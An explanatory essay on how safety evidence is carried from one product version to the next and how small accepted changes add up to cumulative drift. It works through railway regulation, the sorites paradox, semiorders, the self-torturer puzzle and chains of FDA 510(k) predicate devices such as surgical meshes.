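# Cumulative drift in safety arguments that rest on similarity to the previous version

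## How one version's safety evidence is carried over to the next

Cumulative drift is the total difference between the current version of a system and the last version that anyone assessed directly. It builds up when people accept each new version of a medical device, aircraft, computer program or AI model because it is close enough to the one before. Each change may be small, and people may have good reason to judge it so, but after enough approvals the version in use can be very different from any they examined.

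Each approval relies on a similarity argument, in which a new version is considered acceptable because it differs little from an earlier accepted version. The alternative is a full assessment, which relies on direct evidence about the version itself, such as tests, design analysis or records of its use.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks of a system are as low as is reasonably practicable. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, describe how engineers build one. The parties first agree on a goal, for instance that a radiation device must not harm people. The developers then make a specific claim (the beam will never exceed a certain intensity) and support it with evidence that others can verify (a mechanical interlock limits the beam, and extensive tests show that the interlock works). Suppose the maker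 redesigns the control panel a year later. It can test the interlock again, or it can make a similarity argument that last year's tests still hold because the new panel leaves the interlock unchanged.

### The parts of the argument

Philosophers would file this under analogy. An analogical argument, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share some further similarity. Such a conclusion generally has more or less support; it does not follow with certainty. In a similarity argument the accepted similarities are those of design, function and use, and the further one is safety. Written out, the argument has four parts:

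1. There is a reference version (the earlier version with which the new one is compared), and there is evidence that it was acceptable.
2. These are the differences between the reference version and the new version.
3. None of these differences matters for safety.
4. Therefore the new version is acceptable too.

Most of the visible work goes into listing the differences between the two versions and judging which ones matter. The list can include only differences that someone thought to look for. When developers can measure a property, they often judge its difference against a tolerance, which is the largest difference they will accept in one comparison.

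The first part, the evidence that the reference version was acceptable, usually gets less attention because it looks settled. But the argument is worded the same way in two quite different situations, one where the reference version had a full assessment of its own and one where it was accepted because it resembled a still earlier version.

### Why people use it, and when one step is sound

The first advantage of carrying over safety evidence from the previous version is lower cost. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, describes the review of safety arguments as manual, often lengthy, and dependent on expensive expertise. The tests and analyses that support the argument add to this cost. A developer who had to repeat all of this work after each change would release few changes, including those that fix faults.

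The other attraction is that most of the old evidence still applies. A new control panel does not weaken a mechanical interlock, so repeating the interlock tests would teach the maker very little. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) note that engineers have long used the failure history of older systems to assess new ones, typically for mechanical and hardware-only systems, and that software makes this harder. One difficulty is that changing a single line of a program can alter its output for seemingly unrelated inputs, whereas a mechanical change tends to affect the parts around it.

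European railway law has unusually explicit rules for a single step of this kind. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) lets a company that makes a significant change to a railway show that a risk is acceptable by following a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. Comparison saves a good deal of work, because the company may limit its search for hazards to checking that the reference system is relevant and identifying where the new system deviates from it. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015), adds that the company need not also explicitly estimate risks that it has already shown to be acceptable in this way.

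In return, the reference system has to meet four conditions:

- it has proved in use that its safety level is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval in the country where the change is to take place;
- its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system;
- it operates under similar operational conditions;
- it operates under similar environmental conditions.

Where the new system differs from the reference system, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe, using either another reference system or one of the other two methods. If the company cannot show this, it must add safety measures for the differences.

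The railway rules therefore do not exempt a difference just because it is small. The old evidence covers what has stayed the same, but each change needs its own support. By this standard, a single step from one version to the next is sound if the evidence for the reference version is good, the list of differences includes every one relevant to safety, each listed difference is either harmless for a reason someone can state or supported by new evidence, and the new version will do the same work in the same surroundings.

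The railway rules are also stricter than much everyday practice, since "at least the same safety level" does not allow a slightly worse version. If companies could demonstrate this perfectly every time, the last version in a series could never be less safe than the first. But no test is that precise, so a developer who tries to show "no worse" will usually show only "no worse by more than an amount we can detect". That amount is a tolerance, even if nobody has written it down.

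### How a chain forms

Once people accept a new version, it becomes the obvious reference for the next one, because it is in use, it is familiar, and the next version differs from it in few ways. A chain is a series of similarity arguments in which each accepted version becomes the comparison for the next.

In an invented example, a hospital uses a program that reads scans and flags patients who may have a certain disease. A full assessment of the original version showed that it finds 95% of cases. The hospital approves an update if its detection rate is at most one percentage point below that of the version it replaces. It approves the first update, which finds 94%. It also approves the second, which finds 93%, because it compares that update with the first and not with the original. If each later update also loses one point, the tenth finds 85%.

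| Version | Cases found | Fall since the version before | Fall since the original | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | – | – | Accepted after full assessment |
| Update 1 | 94% | 1 point | 1 point | Approved |
| Update 2 | 93% | 1 point | 2 points | Approved |
| Update 5 | 90% | 1 point | 5 points | Approved |
| Update 9 | 86% | 1 point | 9 points | Approved |
| Update 10 | 85% | 1 point | 10 points | Approved |

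The original missed five cases in every hundred, and the tenth update misses fifteen, although nobody broke the rule, hid a result or miscalculated. If the developer had offered the tenth update as a direct replacement for the original, it would have failed the same rule, because the fall is ten times the tolerance. This is what philosophers call a sorites argument, which moves from a clear case to its opposite by steps too small to matter.

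The hospital measured the detection rate of each update, so it had the 85% figure on file, but the approval rule only compared each figure with the previous one. Nobody had to ask whether 85% was good enough. The original assessment may also have covered false alarms, rare forms of the disease and the program's behaviour on poor images, and the hospital may not have tested those since.

The example is also a worst case because every update makes the system worse. Real updates improve some things and damage others, and the last version can score higher than the first. But the hospital's rule doesn't ensure this. It allows the entire decline, and a hospital that checks only the latest difference cannot tell whether scores are fluctuating around 95% or steadily falling.

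The railway condition that the reference system must "still qualify for approval" might have stopped this, depending on what approval means. If the hospital also had a fixed floor of 90%, the sixth update, at 89%, would have failed. But if approval means only that a version is within a point of its predecessor, every version in the chain qualifies and the condition adds nothing.

### The system, the standard and the conditions of use

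In the screening example, the program changes while the rule and the patients stay the same. This is drift in the system, which is what people usually mean by drift. But an accepted safety claim also depends on the standard used to accept it and on the conditions in which people use the system, and either can drift even if the system does not change.

Suppose the hospital never updates the program, but the staff who run the yearly check drop the hardest scans from the test set, or widen the tolerance from one point to two because an earlier two-point fall did no visible harm. The program may now pass where it would once have failed, even though only the standard has changed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls a group's gradual acceptance of what its own standard once ruled out "normalization of deviance."

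Or suppose that the program and the standard stay fixed, but the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to screen much younger patients. The original 95% applied to the program with the old scanner and the old patients. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) treats a system's reliability as depending on several things, including its design, production, usage and maintenance. Data from an old system reflect the old combination of these, so they will often be a poor guide once the system, its usage or its environment has changed.

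In practice, the kinds of drift occur together. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, fed by leaked fuel, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had classed the hazard of fuel leakage as "improbable" based on in-service records. Yuan and Kelly, drawing on the later inquiry, point out that the Nimrod had been modified to allow refuelling in flight. This changed both the aircraft and how crews used it, so the earlier service record came from a somewhat different aircraft doing a somewhat different job.

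Under the European Commission's 2013 rules, a railway assessor must accept another assessor's earlier work on the same system only if the company shows that the functional, operational and environmental conditions are the same and that equivalent criteria for accepting risk applied. A reviewer of a similarity argument can use these conditions as a checklist, while allowing for slight changes in the system itself.

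### What the critical questions test

Argumentation theorists have a standard way to probe this sort of reasoning, which uses schemes and critical questions. A scheme is a template of premises and conclusion for a common type of argument, and its critical questions target the places where arguments of that type tend to be weak. *Similarity, precedent and argument from analogy* (Walton, 2010) takes this scheme for analogy as basic: one case is generally similar to another, and some proposition is true in the first, so it is true in the second. *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy* (Walton, 2014) uses the usual terms for the two cases, "source case" for the first and "target case" for the second. In a similarity argument, the source case is the reference version, the target case is the new version, and the proposition is that the version is acceptable.

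Three critical questions go with the scheme. In the 2014 wording, slightly simplified, they are:

1. Do the two cases differ in ways that would undermine the force of the similarity?
2. Is the conclusion the right one to draw in the source case?
3. Is there some other case, also similar to the source case, in which a different conclusion is the right one?

Walton's scheme for argument from precedent more closely matches what happens in a chain of versions. In this scheme, someone has already decided the source case by applying a rule, and the new case is similar in relevant respects, so the same rule should apply and produce the same finding. An approval likewise leaves behind both an accepted version and a way of deciding about the next. Walton treats precedent as a kind of analogy, so a reviewer can ask the same three questions about it.

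These three questions would expose many bad similarity arguments, but they can miss cumulative drift. The tenth update of the screening program passes all three: it differs from the ninth by one point, which is within the tolerance; the hospital approved the ninth; and it has approved every similar version. The other nine updates also pass, so a reviewer could check all thirty answers without learning that the program has lost ten points.

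The scheme covers a source case, a target case and perhaps a counterexample, but not the number of steps already taken or how the source case came to be accepted. The second question comes closest to addressing these. A persistent reviewer could ask why the ninth update was acceptable, be told that it resembled the eighth, and continue back to the original, where there is real evidence to examine. But the question doesn't require this, and the answer at each step is "yes". The third question could expose the problem if the hospital happened to have rejected a rival program that found 85% of cases.

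Safety engineers have adapted the method without closing this gap. Yuan and Kelly set out ten schemes for computer safety, but none covers similarity to a previous version. They do name argument from component reuse as one that others could add. The closest of the ten is argument from historical data. One of its critical questions, prompted by the Nimrod aircraft, is whether any changes have invalidated past experience. This question suits a chain of updates better than Walton's three questions, but it doesn't specify when to start counting changes. At the tenth update, an assessor could count ten changes since the original or only the one small change since the ninth update.

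The railway rules address accumulated changes separately from the rules on comparison. Before a company makes a change that affects safety, it must decide whether the change is significant. The European Commission requires the company to consider, as part of that decision, recent safety-related changes to the same system that it judged not significant at the time.

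## Why "close enough" does not pass along a chain

A railway company needs to look back at its earlier minor changes because "close enough" does not pass along a chain. If one version is acceptable, a second is close to it, and a third is close to the second, the third may still not be good enough. It is easy to assume otherwise because sameness does pass along a chain. If A weighs exactly as much as B, and B exactly as much as C, then A weighs as much as C. Philosophers have known a puzzle based on this difference between closeness and sameness for about 2,400 years.

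### The heap and the version

The puzzle is the sorites paradox, from the Greek *soros*, a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), scholars usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. It goes like this:

1. A million grains of wheat make a heap.
2. If some number of grains makes a heap, then one grain fewer also makes a heap.
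3. Therefore a single grain makes a heap.

The conclusion follows from applying the second line 999,999 times. The same argument for versions of a product, with δ (delta) for the tolerance, is:

1. Version 0 is acceptable, because a full assessment showed that it is.
2. If a version is acceptable, then so is any version that differs from it by at most δ.
3. Each version in the chain differs from the one before it by at most δ.
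4. Therefore version *n* is acceptable, however large *n* is.

Suppose a tram stopped in 40 metres from a set speed when engineers fully assessed it. The operator accepts new brake software if it adds at most one metre to the stopping distance of the software it replaces. Everyone agrees that 40 metres is acceptable on these streets and that 80 metres is not. But if every update adds the full metre, the tram will need 80 metres to stop after forty updates, and it will still count as acceptable under this rule.

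The argument must fail at the tolerance premise, the premise that a difference of at most δ never turns an acceptable version into an unacceptable one. The full assessment supports the claim about version 0, tests support the claim about the size of each step, and the logic is simple. We can test the tolerance premise by running the argument backwards from the tram that needs 80 metres, which is unacceptable. If one metre never matters, a tram that needs 79 metres is unacceptable too, and after forty such steps, so is the original. The premise cannot be true, because it lets us prove that the same tram is both acceptable and unacceptable.

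People believe the premise because it holds from most starting points, where one metre makes no difference to whether the tram is acceptable. A reviewer who looks at one update will probably see such a case. But the argument needs the premise to hold from every starting point in the chain. Relying on the premise also does no visible harm while the chain is short, or while updates happen to shorten the stopping distance as often as they lengthen it, so an operator could rely on it for years and take the good results as proof that it works.

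### The missing property

The relation "differs by at most δ" is reflexive, since every version differs from itself by zero, and symmetric, since if A is within δ of B then B is within δ of A. Unlike sameness, it is not transitive, because A can be within δ of B, and B within δ of C, while A and C are further apart than δ. For example, suppose δ is one metre and three versions of a tram have stopping distances of 40, 41 and 42 metres. Each version is within δ of the previous one, but the first and third differ by two metres.

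Economists had generally assumed that indifference is transitive, so that someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of preference without this assumption, because people cannot perfectly discriminate between things they value. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, repeats Luce's best-known example. Someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Across 401 cups, the sugar increases from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but not between the first and the last.

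Luce called the kind of ordering behind such preferences a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved, for any finite set of items, that a relation "clearly better than" is a semiorder exactly when we can give each item a number *u* such that

x is clearly better than y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

The underlying quantity can therefore follow a perfectly regular scale even when every judgment in a series is "no clear difference", as with the coffee, which gets sweeter with every cup.

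In a semiorder, "clearly worse" is transitive, but "not clearly different" is not. If version 8 is clearly worse than version 4, and version 4 is clearly worse than version 0, then version 8 is clearly worse than version 0. A reviewer can therefore combine findings of decline along a chain, but eight findings of "no clear difference" between successive versions do not show that versions 0 and 8 are alike.

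### How far *n* steps can go

Although closeness isn't transitive, the chain does put some limit on the total. The difference between version 0 and version *n* cannot be larger than the sum of the differences along the way. If none of those exceeds δ, then

total difference ≤ δ + δ + … + δ = *n*δ.

After 16 updates, the tram's stopping distance can have changed by at most 16 metres. It changes that much only if every update shifts it by the full tolerance in the same direction, as happened with the screening program in the hospital example.

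If the direction of each step is random, the total will usually be much smaller. Suppose each update adds or removes exactly one metre, with equal chances and regardless of earlier updates. After 16 updates, the square of the total is the sum of 16 squared steps, each equal to 1, plus products of pairs of different steps. Those products are +1 as often as −1, so they average zero. The average squared total is therefore 16, and its square root, 4 metres, is the usual measure of the typical total. For *n* steps of size δ, it is δ times the square root of *n*.

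| Updates | Largest possible total | Typical total if directions are random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 m | 2 m |
| 16 | 16 m | 4 m |
| 100 | 100 m | 10 m |

Some chains drift further than the typical total. With random directions, about one chain in thirteen will be 8 metres or more from where it began after 16 updates. The typical total also keeps growing, though more slowly, so even a random chain will drift beyond what its original assessment covered if it runs for long enough.

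A more serious problem is that the directions may not be random. Developers change products for reasons, and the same reason often lies behind many changes. If passengers complain about jolts and each brake update makes the ride a little smoother, each may also lengthen the stopping distance. Drug researchers worry about a similar accumulation of small losses, which they call bio-creep. Even a slight tendency in one direction eventually exceeds the random scatter. Suppose that five updates in eight add a metre to the stopping distance and three in eight remove one, an average increase of a quarter of a metre per update. After 16 updates the expected increase is 4 metres, about the same as the random scatter. After 100 it is 25 metres, while the scatter is still just under 10. An assessor who wants to use the smaller, square-root figure therefore needs evidence that the changes do not tend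 in one direction, and without that evidence *n*δ is the only safe bound.

### What the answers to the paradox mean for an assessor

Philosophers still disagree about why the tolerance premise fails. They mostly discuss words such as "heap" and "tall", but "acceptable" is vague in the same way, and each of their main explanations suggests a different way to handle a chain.

**There is a sharp boundary, but nobody can know where it is.** Timothy Williamson is the best-known recent defender of this view. The tram might stop being acceptable at 47.3 metres because of countless facts about how people use the word "acceptable", but no one could work out the boundary from those facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even the view's supporters find it counterintuitive. The most useful part of the view for an assessor is Williamson's "margin for error" principle: if someone *knows*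 that a version is acceptable, then a slightly different version *is* acceptable. From a full assessment of version 0 we may infer that version 1 is acceptable, but the principle doesn't establish that we know this in the way needed for another step. For that we need evidence that version 1 is acceptable by some margin.

Each step in the wrong direction along a chain uses up some of the margin, but people tend to treat each acceptance as if it restored the full margin. If the first assessment showed that the tram would still be safe at 45 metres, it covers five updates of one metre each, but not a sixth. This holds whether or not the boundary is sharp.

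**There are many boundaries, all equally good.** Kit Fine and Rosanna Keefe, among others, defend supervaluationism, the view that a vague word can be made precise in several reasonable ways and that a statement is true if it is true on all of them. Suppose the reasonable limits for the tram are 46, 48 and 50 metres. If each update adds a metre, versions 1 to 6 are acceptable on every limit, and from version 11 onwards none are. Versions 7 to 10 pass on some limits and fail on others, so it is neither true nor false that they are acceptable. The tolerance premise is false, because every limit has a last acceptable version. But that version differs from limit to limit, so it isn't true of any particular version that it is the last.

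Critics object to saying that a cut-off exists when no particular point is definitely the cut-off. They also point out that the range of reasonable limits has blurred edges, since it is unclear, for example, why 45 metres should be excluded. Still, the method is easy to turn into a procedure. Before the chain begins, the operator can ask the people responsible what strictest and loosest limits they would defend, and treat any version that falls between the two as undecided. Someone with the authority to do so must then decide on that version, and a reviewer should not let it through just because the previous version was also undecided.

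**Acceptability comes in degrees.** On this view, "version 7 is acceptable" can be mostly true and "version 10 is acceptable" barely true. Each claim of the form "if this version is acceptable, so is the next" falls only slightly short of full truth, which is why we believe it, but the shortfalls add up. Dorothy Edgington's version of the theory keeps classical logic and treats the sorites argument as valid, so it locates the fault in the premises. Critics usually object that the numbers seem invented, since it is hard to say why a statement should be 0.7 true and not 0.6. But an assessor who rejects degrees of truth can still add up the shortfalls, because ordinary probabilities of being right behave in the same way.

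**The speaker's verdicts shift along the way.** Diana Raffman's 1994 account starts with the forced march, an exercise in which a speaker goes through a series and gives a verdict on each item. At some point the speaker switches, for example from "blue" to "not blue". Raffman hypothesizes that the speaker then also becomes inclined to call some of the preceding items "not blue", despite having called them blue moments before. Because the whole category shifts at once, the speaker never draws a line between two neighbours. Raffman adds that two neighbours do deserve the same verdict when we judge them *as a pair*, but people confuse this with the claim that an item keeps that verdict when we judge it alone, which doesn't follow.

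Critics object that this explains only the psychology of the forced march and does not solve the logical puzzle. That is a fair complaint about a theory of vagueness, but it matters less here, because a committee that approves one update after another is on a forced march. It compares versions in pairs, in order, which makes it hardest to insist on a difference. Delia Graff Fara, who believes that boundaries exist but cannot be known, similarly argues that telling two very similar things apart takes more effort than it is worth, especially while we are actively comparing them. An assessor can break the pattern by showing reviewers a single version without its predecessor, or by asking them to judge version 3 again after they have judged version 12.

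In later work, Raffman proposes that a vague word has many permissible places to stop applying it. Each is arbitrary, but a competent speaker must stop at one of them. This gives the operator a good reply to a developer who asks why it refused an update at 47 metres after accepting one at 46. The operator can admit that a limit of 48 would have been just as defensible without conceding that having no limit would be.

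### Adding up small doubts

The logician Ernest Adams showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Uncertainty here means one minus probability, so a statement held at 98% has an uncertainty of 2%.

In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that each premise is false.

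Now take a chain of twelve updates in which reviewers are 98% sure, each time, that the change is harmless. Assume for simplicity that version 0 is certainly acceptable, and that version 12 is acceptable if all twelve changes are harmless together. Then:

- the twelve uncertainties add up to 12 × 2% = 24%, so the argument guarantees only 76% for version 12;
- if the twelve judgments are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 78%;
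- if the judgments stand or fall together, for instance because they all depend on the same test rig, the chance that all are right is still 98%.

The true probability that version 12 is acceptable may be higher than any of these figures, since it can be acceptable even if one of the judgments was wrong. But the chain alone doesn't justify claiming a higher figure. The 98% in the last case is also less reassuring than it seems, because one fault in the rig would undermine all twelve approvals.

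Most people would treat a 98% judgment as certain and build on it. Doing this once is harmless, but the ignored uncertainty adds up when it is repeated. After fifty such steps the summed uncertainty reaches 100%, so there is no longer any guarantee that the whole chain is right. If the judgments are independent, the chance that all fifty are right is about 36%. To guarantee 95% confidence after twelve steps, reviewers would have to be about 99.6% sure of each.

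The same arithmetic helps explain the paradox of the heap. Suppose each of the 999,999 steps from a million grains down to one has an uncertainty of one in a million. Each step seems safe to accept, but their uncertainties add up to almost 100%. A valid argument can therefore lead from premises that are each nearly certain to a false conclusion. Edgington applies this kind of sum to degrees of truth.

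Adams's result also bears on the "harmless together" assumption. If two changes might be harmless separately but dangerous in combination, the argument is not valid without the further premise that the changes do not interact, and that premise adds its own uncertainty.

### When every step is reasonable

Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, devised a case suggesting that even a careful person who makes no mistake about words or probabilities is not safe from these problems. White (2015) quotes it in full in *The Problem of Self-Torture*.

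A man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the increments are so small that he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may compare different settings before the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays there or advances by one, and he can never go back. Each advance earns him $10,000. At every setting it seems sensible to advance, since he'll feel no worse and be richer. But at setting 1,000 he would be in such pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to switch the device off.

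He knows exactly what the later settings are like, because his weekly trials let him compare setting 0 with setting 600. He gets into trouble because he can only ever choose between the current setting and the next. The hospital with the screening program had every detection rate on file and was in much the same position.

White notes that defenders of orthodox theories of rational choice deny that the case is a real puzzle. They argue that at some setting, moving to the next one cannot be worth the money, even as a single choice. If they are right, one of the man's steps was a mistake, though he could not feel which. Those who accept the puzzle have offered three main accounts of what he should do.

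The most common solution is that the self-torturer should choose a stopping point at the start and keep to it. Quinn, who held a view of this kind, thought a reasonable plan remains binding if it correctly anticipated the facts. White agrees that planning is good advice but objects that failing to follow a plan cannot explain the error. A man who never makes a plan, vaguely expects to stop in time, and ends up at setting 1,000 has clearly gone wrong, even though he has broken no plan.

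Sergio Tenenbaum and Raffman locate the error in the whole pattern of choices. A life relatively free of pain is a vague goal, and no single advance ruins it, just as missing any single hour at the desk would not make a book fail. The man is irrational because he never stopped, even if each advance was permissible on its own. For the same reason, it can sometimes be rational for him to refuse a step that looks better by itself.

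White proposes that we judge the man's choices by the plan or plans he could reasonably have adopted at the outset, whether or not he adopted one. This seems the most useful account for an assessor who inherits a chain. Often nobody set a cumulative limit (the largest total difference allowed before a new full assessment) when the chain began, and the developer can truthfully say that no update broke a rule. On White's approach this is not a defence, because the assessor can ask what limit a sensible operator would have set when the tram stopped in 40 metres, and hold version 12 to that limit.

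The comparison with the self-torturer has limits. Developers can often go back to an earlier version, and an update may improve safety, whereas the self-torturer gains only money. Both differences make a chain easier to manage, provided that someone looks beyond the next step.

### Whether a fixed number solves the problem

An engineer may think this problem arises only with vague words. If the standard is "stops within 50 metres" rather than "acceptable", the tolerance premise is plainly false, because a tram that stops in 51 metres fails even though one that stops in 50 passes.

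This is largely right, but the number has to apply to the version itself, or to its total distance from a fixed version. "Adds at most one metre to the previous version's stopping distance" is just as precise as "stops within 50 metres", but it allows unlimited drift, because precision doesn't make a relation transitive.

Measurement can help in a similar way. According to *Transitive indistinguishability and approximate measurement with standard finite ratio scale representations* (2006), "I can't tell these apart" is not transitive when people compare objects directly, but it becomes transitive when they weigh each object on a standard scale, to within 0.1 gram for example, and count two objects as indistinguishable if they fall in the same interval. If B shares an interval with both A and C, then A and C share it too. However, the results are only approximate, and two nearly identical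 objects may fall on opposite sides of a dividing line.

The fixed limit removes the vagueness but not the measurement error. Suppose the errors in a test of the tram's stopping distance are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a metre. A version that really needs 50.5 metres to stop will pass a 50-metre limit about 16% of the time. If a developer prepares four variants that all need 50.5 metres and tests each once, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. The operator then puts into service a tram that passed its test but exceeds the limit.

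The remedy is to make the test stricter than the limit, leaving a guard band between the two. If the operator demands a measured distance of 49 metres or less, a version that needs 50.5 metres will pass only about once in 700 tests. But the developer of a version measured at 49.2 metres will point out that it is very probably fine, and will argue that it is close enough to 49 to pass.

A fixed limit also covers only the quantity it is set for. The tram could stay under 50 metres for years while its brakes became less reliable in the wet.

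### Slippery slopes and warnings about chains

A warning about a chain need not be a fallacy even if it is a slippery-slope argument, though people will often reply that it is both. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June* post, says that people are too quick to treat slippery-slope arguments as either decisive or outright fallacies. He cites a book on slippery slopes by Douglas Walton, whose critical questions for analogy appeared earlier, for the point that they are practical arguments about likely consequences and not formal proofs.

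In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you may like, materially raises the probability that others will later make decision B, which you oppose. Whether to oppose A then depends on how good A is, how bad B is, and how likely A is to lead to B. Estimating that likelihood requires explaining how A would lead to B. His mechanisms include lower costs for the later step, changed attitudes, political momentum and "small change tolerance", in which people ignore each change because it is small.

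The last of these is closest to a chain of versions. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh describes how judges can move a legal rule from A to B to C to D, although none of them would have gone directly from A to D. Some do it without planning to, by faithfully applying a vague rule slightly beyond its previous uses. They may then tell others, and even themselves, that the rule was always this broad. Elsewhere on the blog, he suggests that opponents let small changes pass because they don't want to look extreme. A reviewer who holds up a release over one metre of stopping distance runs the same risk.

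A bad slippery-slope argument against the tram's tenth update would be: "If we accept another metre, we will end up accepting 80, so we must refuse." It assumes that without a natural place to stop, nobody will stop, although people often stop at arbitrary places. It would also rule out every update, including those that fix faults.

A sound warning does not need a prediction. A reviewer might say that the tram now needs 49 metres to stop, that all nine updates since the last full assessment increased that distance, and that the operator's rule has never limited the total increase. These facts concern the current version and the evidence for it, so they are a reason to examine the total now, even if the developer promises never to release another update.

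The reviewer can also give a sound warning about future drift if a mechanism supports it. The operator's rule provides one, because accepting one update makes the next easier to accept. Once the tenth update is accepted, 50 metres becomes the new reference, so an update at 51 metres can pass even though it would have failed against the 49-metre reference. If the operator instead held every version to a fixed total above the original 40 metres, accepting one update would not change the test for the next, and a reviewer who still predicted a slide would have to find another mechanism.

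## Tracing a chain back to the last version that was assessed

To count the updates that have gone into service since the last full assessment, a reviewer has to work back from the current version one comparison at a time. Often nobody has done this, because each approval required only the name of a reference version, not its history. The best-documented chains are for medical devices in the United States. The regulator there publishes many of its decisions, and researchers have used them to trace hip implants, surgical meshes and AI programs back through dozens of earlier products.

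### How to trace a lineage

A lineage is easiest to check as a graph, in which each version is a point and each comparison is an arrow.

1. Draw an arrow from the current version to every earlier version that its maker cited as a reference. Do the same for each of those, until you reach a version that had a full assessment or the records run out.
2. Beside each arrow, write what people compared, what evidence they had and whose standard they applied. "Flow rate, bench test, within 2% of the previous pump, maker's own limit" is a useful entry, and "equivalent" is not.
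3. Mark the last assessed version on each path. If someone tested only some properties of a later version, list those properties beside it.
4. Count the links from the current version back to the last assessed version.
5. Look for any version that takes one feature from one ancestor and another feature from a second. Ask whether anyone has tested the two together.
6. Find out what happened to each ancestor after its approval, since its maker may have withdrawn it for a fault that its descendants share.

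Suppose a hospital is considering P5, an infusion pump that delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. This example is invented.

| Version | Compared with | What changed | Evidence about the change | Whose standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | – | – | Full assessment | Regulator's |
| P2 | P1 | New motor | Bench test of flow rate | Maker's |
| P3 | P2 | New alarm software | Written description | Maker's |
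| W1 | – | A different pump, with a radio link | None on file | None |
| P4 | P3 for pumping, W1 for the radio | Radio link added | Test of the radio alone | Radio industry's |
| P5 | P4 | Larger drug container | Written description | Maker's |

The path from P5 back to P1 has four links. A bench test covers the new motor, but nobody has tested the alarms since they changed in P3, so the hospital can no longer rely much on their original assessment. The path to W1 has only two links but is worse, because it ends at a pump that nobody assessed. Nobody has checked whether the radio can disturb the motor. P4 was the first pump to have both, and its maker tested the radio by itself.

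The number of links shows how many separate judgments of "close enough" the current version depends on, and the small doubts about each judgment add up. It doesn't measure drift, because one link can involve a complete redesign and ten may be only changes of label.

### Substantial equivalence

A company that wants to sell a moderate-risk medical device in the United States usually sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a 510(k) submission. In it, the company argues that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate device, meaning one already legally on the market. If the FDA agrees, it clears the new device for sale. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval instead, for which the company must show that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), a Washington lawyer's defence of the 510(k) route,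 reports that the FDA issued 2,895 clearances and 44 premarket approvals in the 2013 fiscal year.

The most thorough outside review of the route is the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), which the FDA itself requested from this independent advisory body. It sets out the legal definition that Congress adopted in 1990. A new device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use as the predicate and meets one of two conditions:

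- it has the same technological characteristics as the predicate; or
- it has different ones, but the company's data show that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device, and the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

This is a fairly strict rule for a single step, similar to the European railway rule that a changed system must be at least as safe as its reference. Chains form because the reference can be a device that was itself cleared by comparison. When Congress first required companies to seek permission for new devices, in 1976, it made an exception for those equivalent to devices already on sale. Shapiro notes that Congress expected this exception to be minor and temporary. But the FDA also began to accept predicates themselves cleared through the 510(k) route, a practice known as piggybacking. By 1989 the agency feared that a court might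 rule against the practice, and in 1990 Congress wrote it into law. Since then a company has not had to connect its device to anything from before 1976.

Once the FDA has cleared a device, any company can cite it as a predicate unless the FDA removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded. The FDA estimated that 29% of cleared devices had never gone on sale or were no longer available, and companies could still cite all of them. A company also doesn't have to choose the best predicate. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that a device inferior to the current state of the art can reach the market if its maker finds any eligible predicate that it matches.

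### From hernia mesh to pelvic mesh

Surgeons use mesh to reinforce weak tissue. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) began with all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. They looked up the predicates each maker had listed, then the predicates of those predicates, and so on as far back as the records went.

The median mesh cited only one predicate, and the cited predicates had reached the market only about four and a half years earlier on average. But the median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. Nearly the whole network went back to six meshes sold before 1976, when the law did not require makers to prove that a device was safe or effective. One of these six, Mersilene, had 183 descendants.

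Zargar and Carr also looked for evidence about the eleven meshes with more than 100 descendants each, in effect searching for the last assessed version. Two were from before 1976, and the FDA's website had nothing on their safety or effectiveness. Six more had no public summary. The makers of the other three reported bench tests, such as burst strength, but no clinical data. The FDA's full files may contain more than the public summaries, but an outsider tracing these lines back will find no version with a full assessment.

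Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017), in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, traced forward instead of back. Pelvic organ prolapse occurs when organs such as the bladder drop against the vaginal wall, and surgeons began to treat it with mesh inserted through the vagina. The researchers searched FDA databases for every later device that relied on two early products, Mersilene and the ProteGen sling of 1996. They found 61, and none of the submissions contained evidence from a clinical trial. For the products that were eventually tested in randomised trials, the first results appeared a median of five years after clearance, and in one case fourteen years after.

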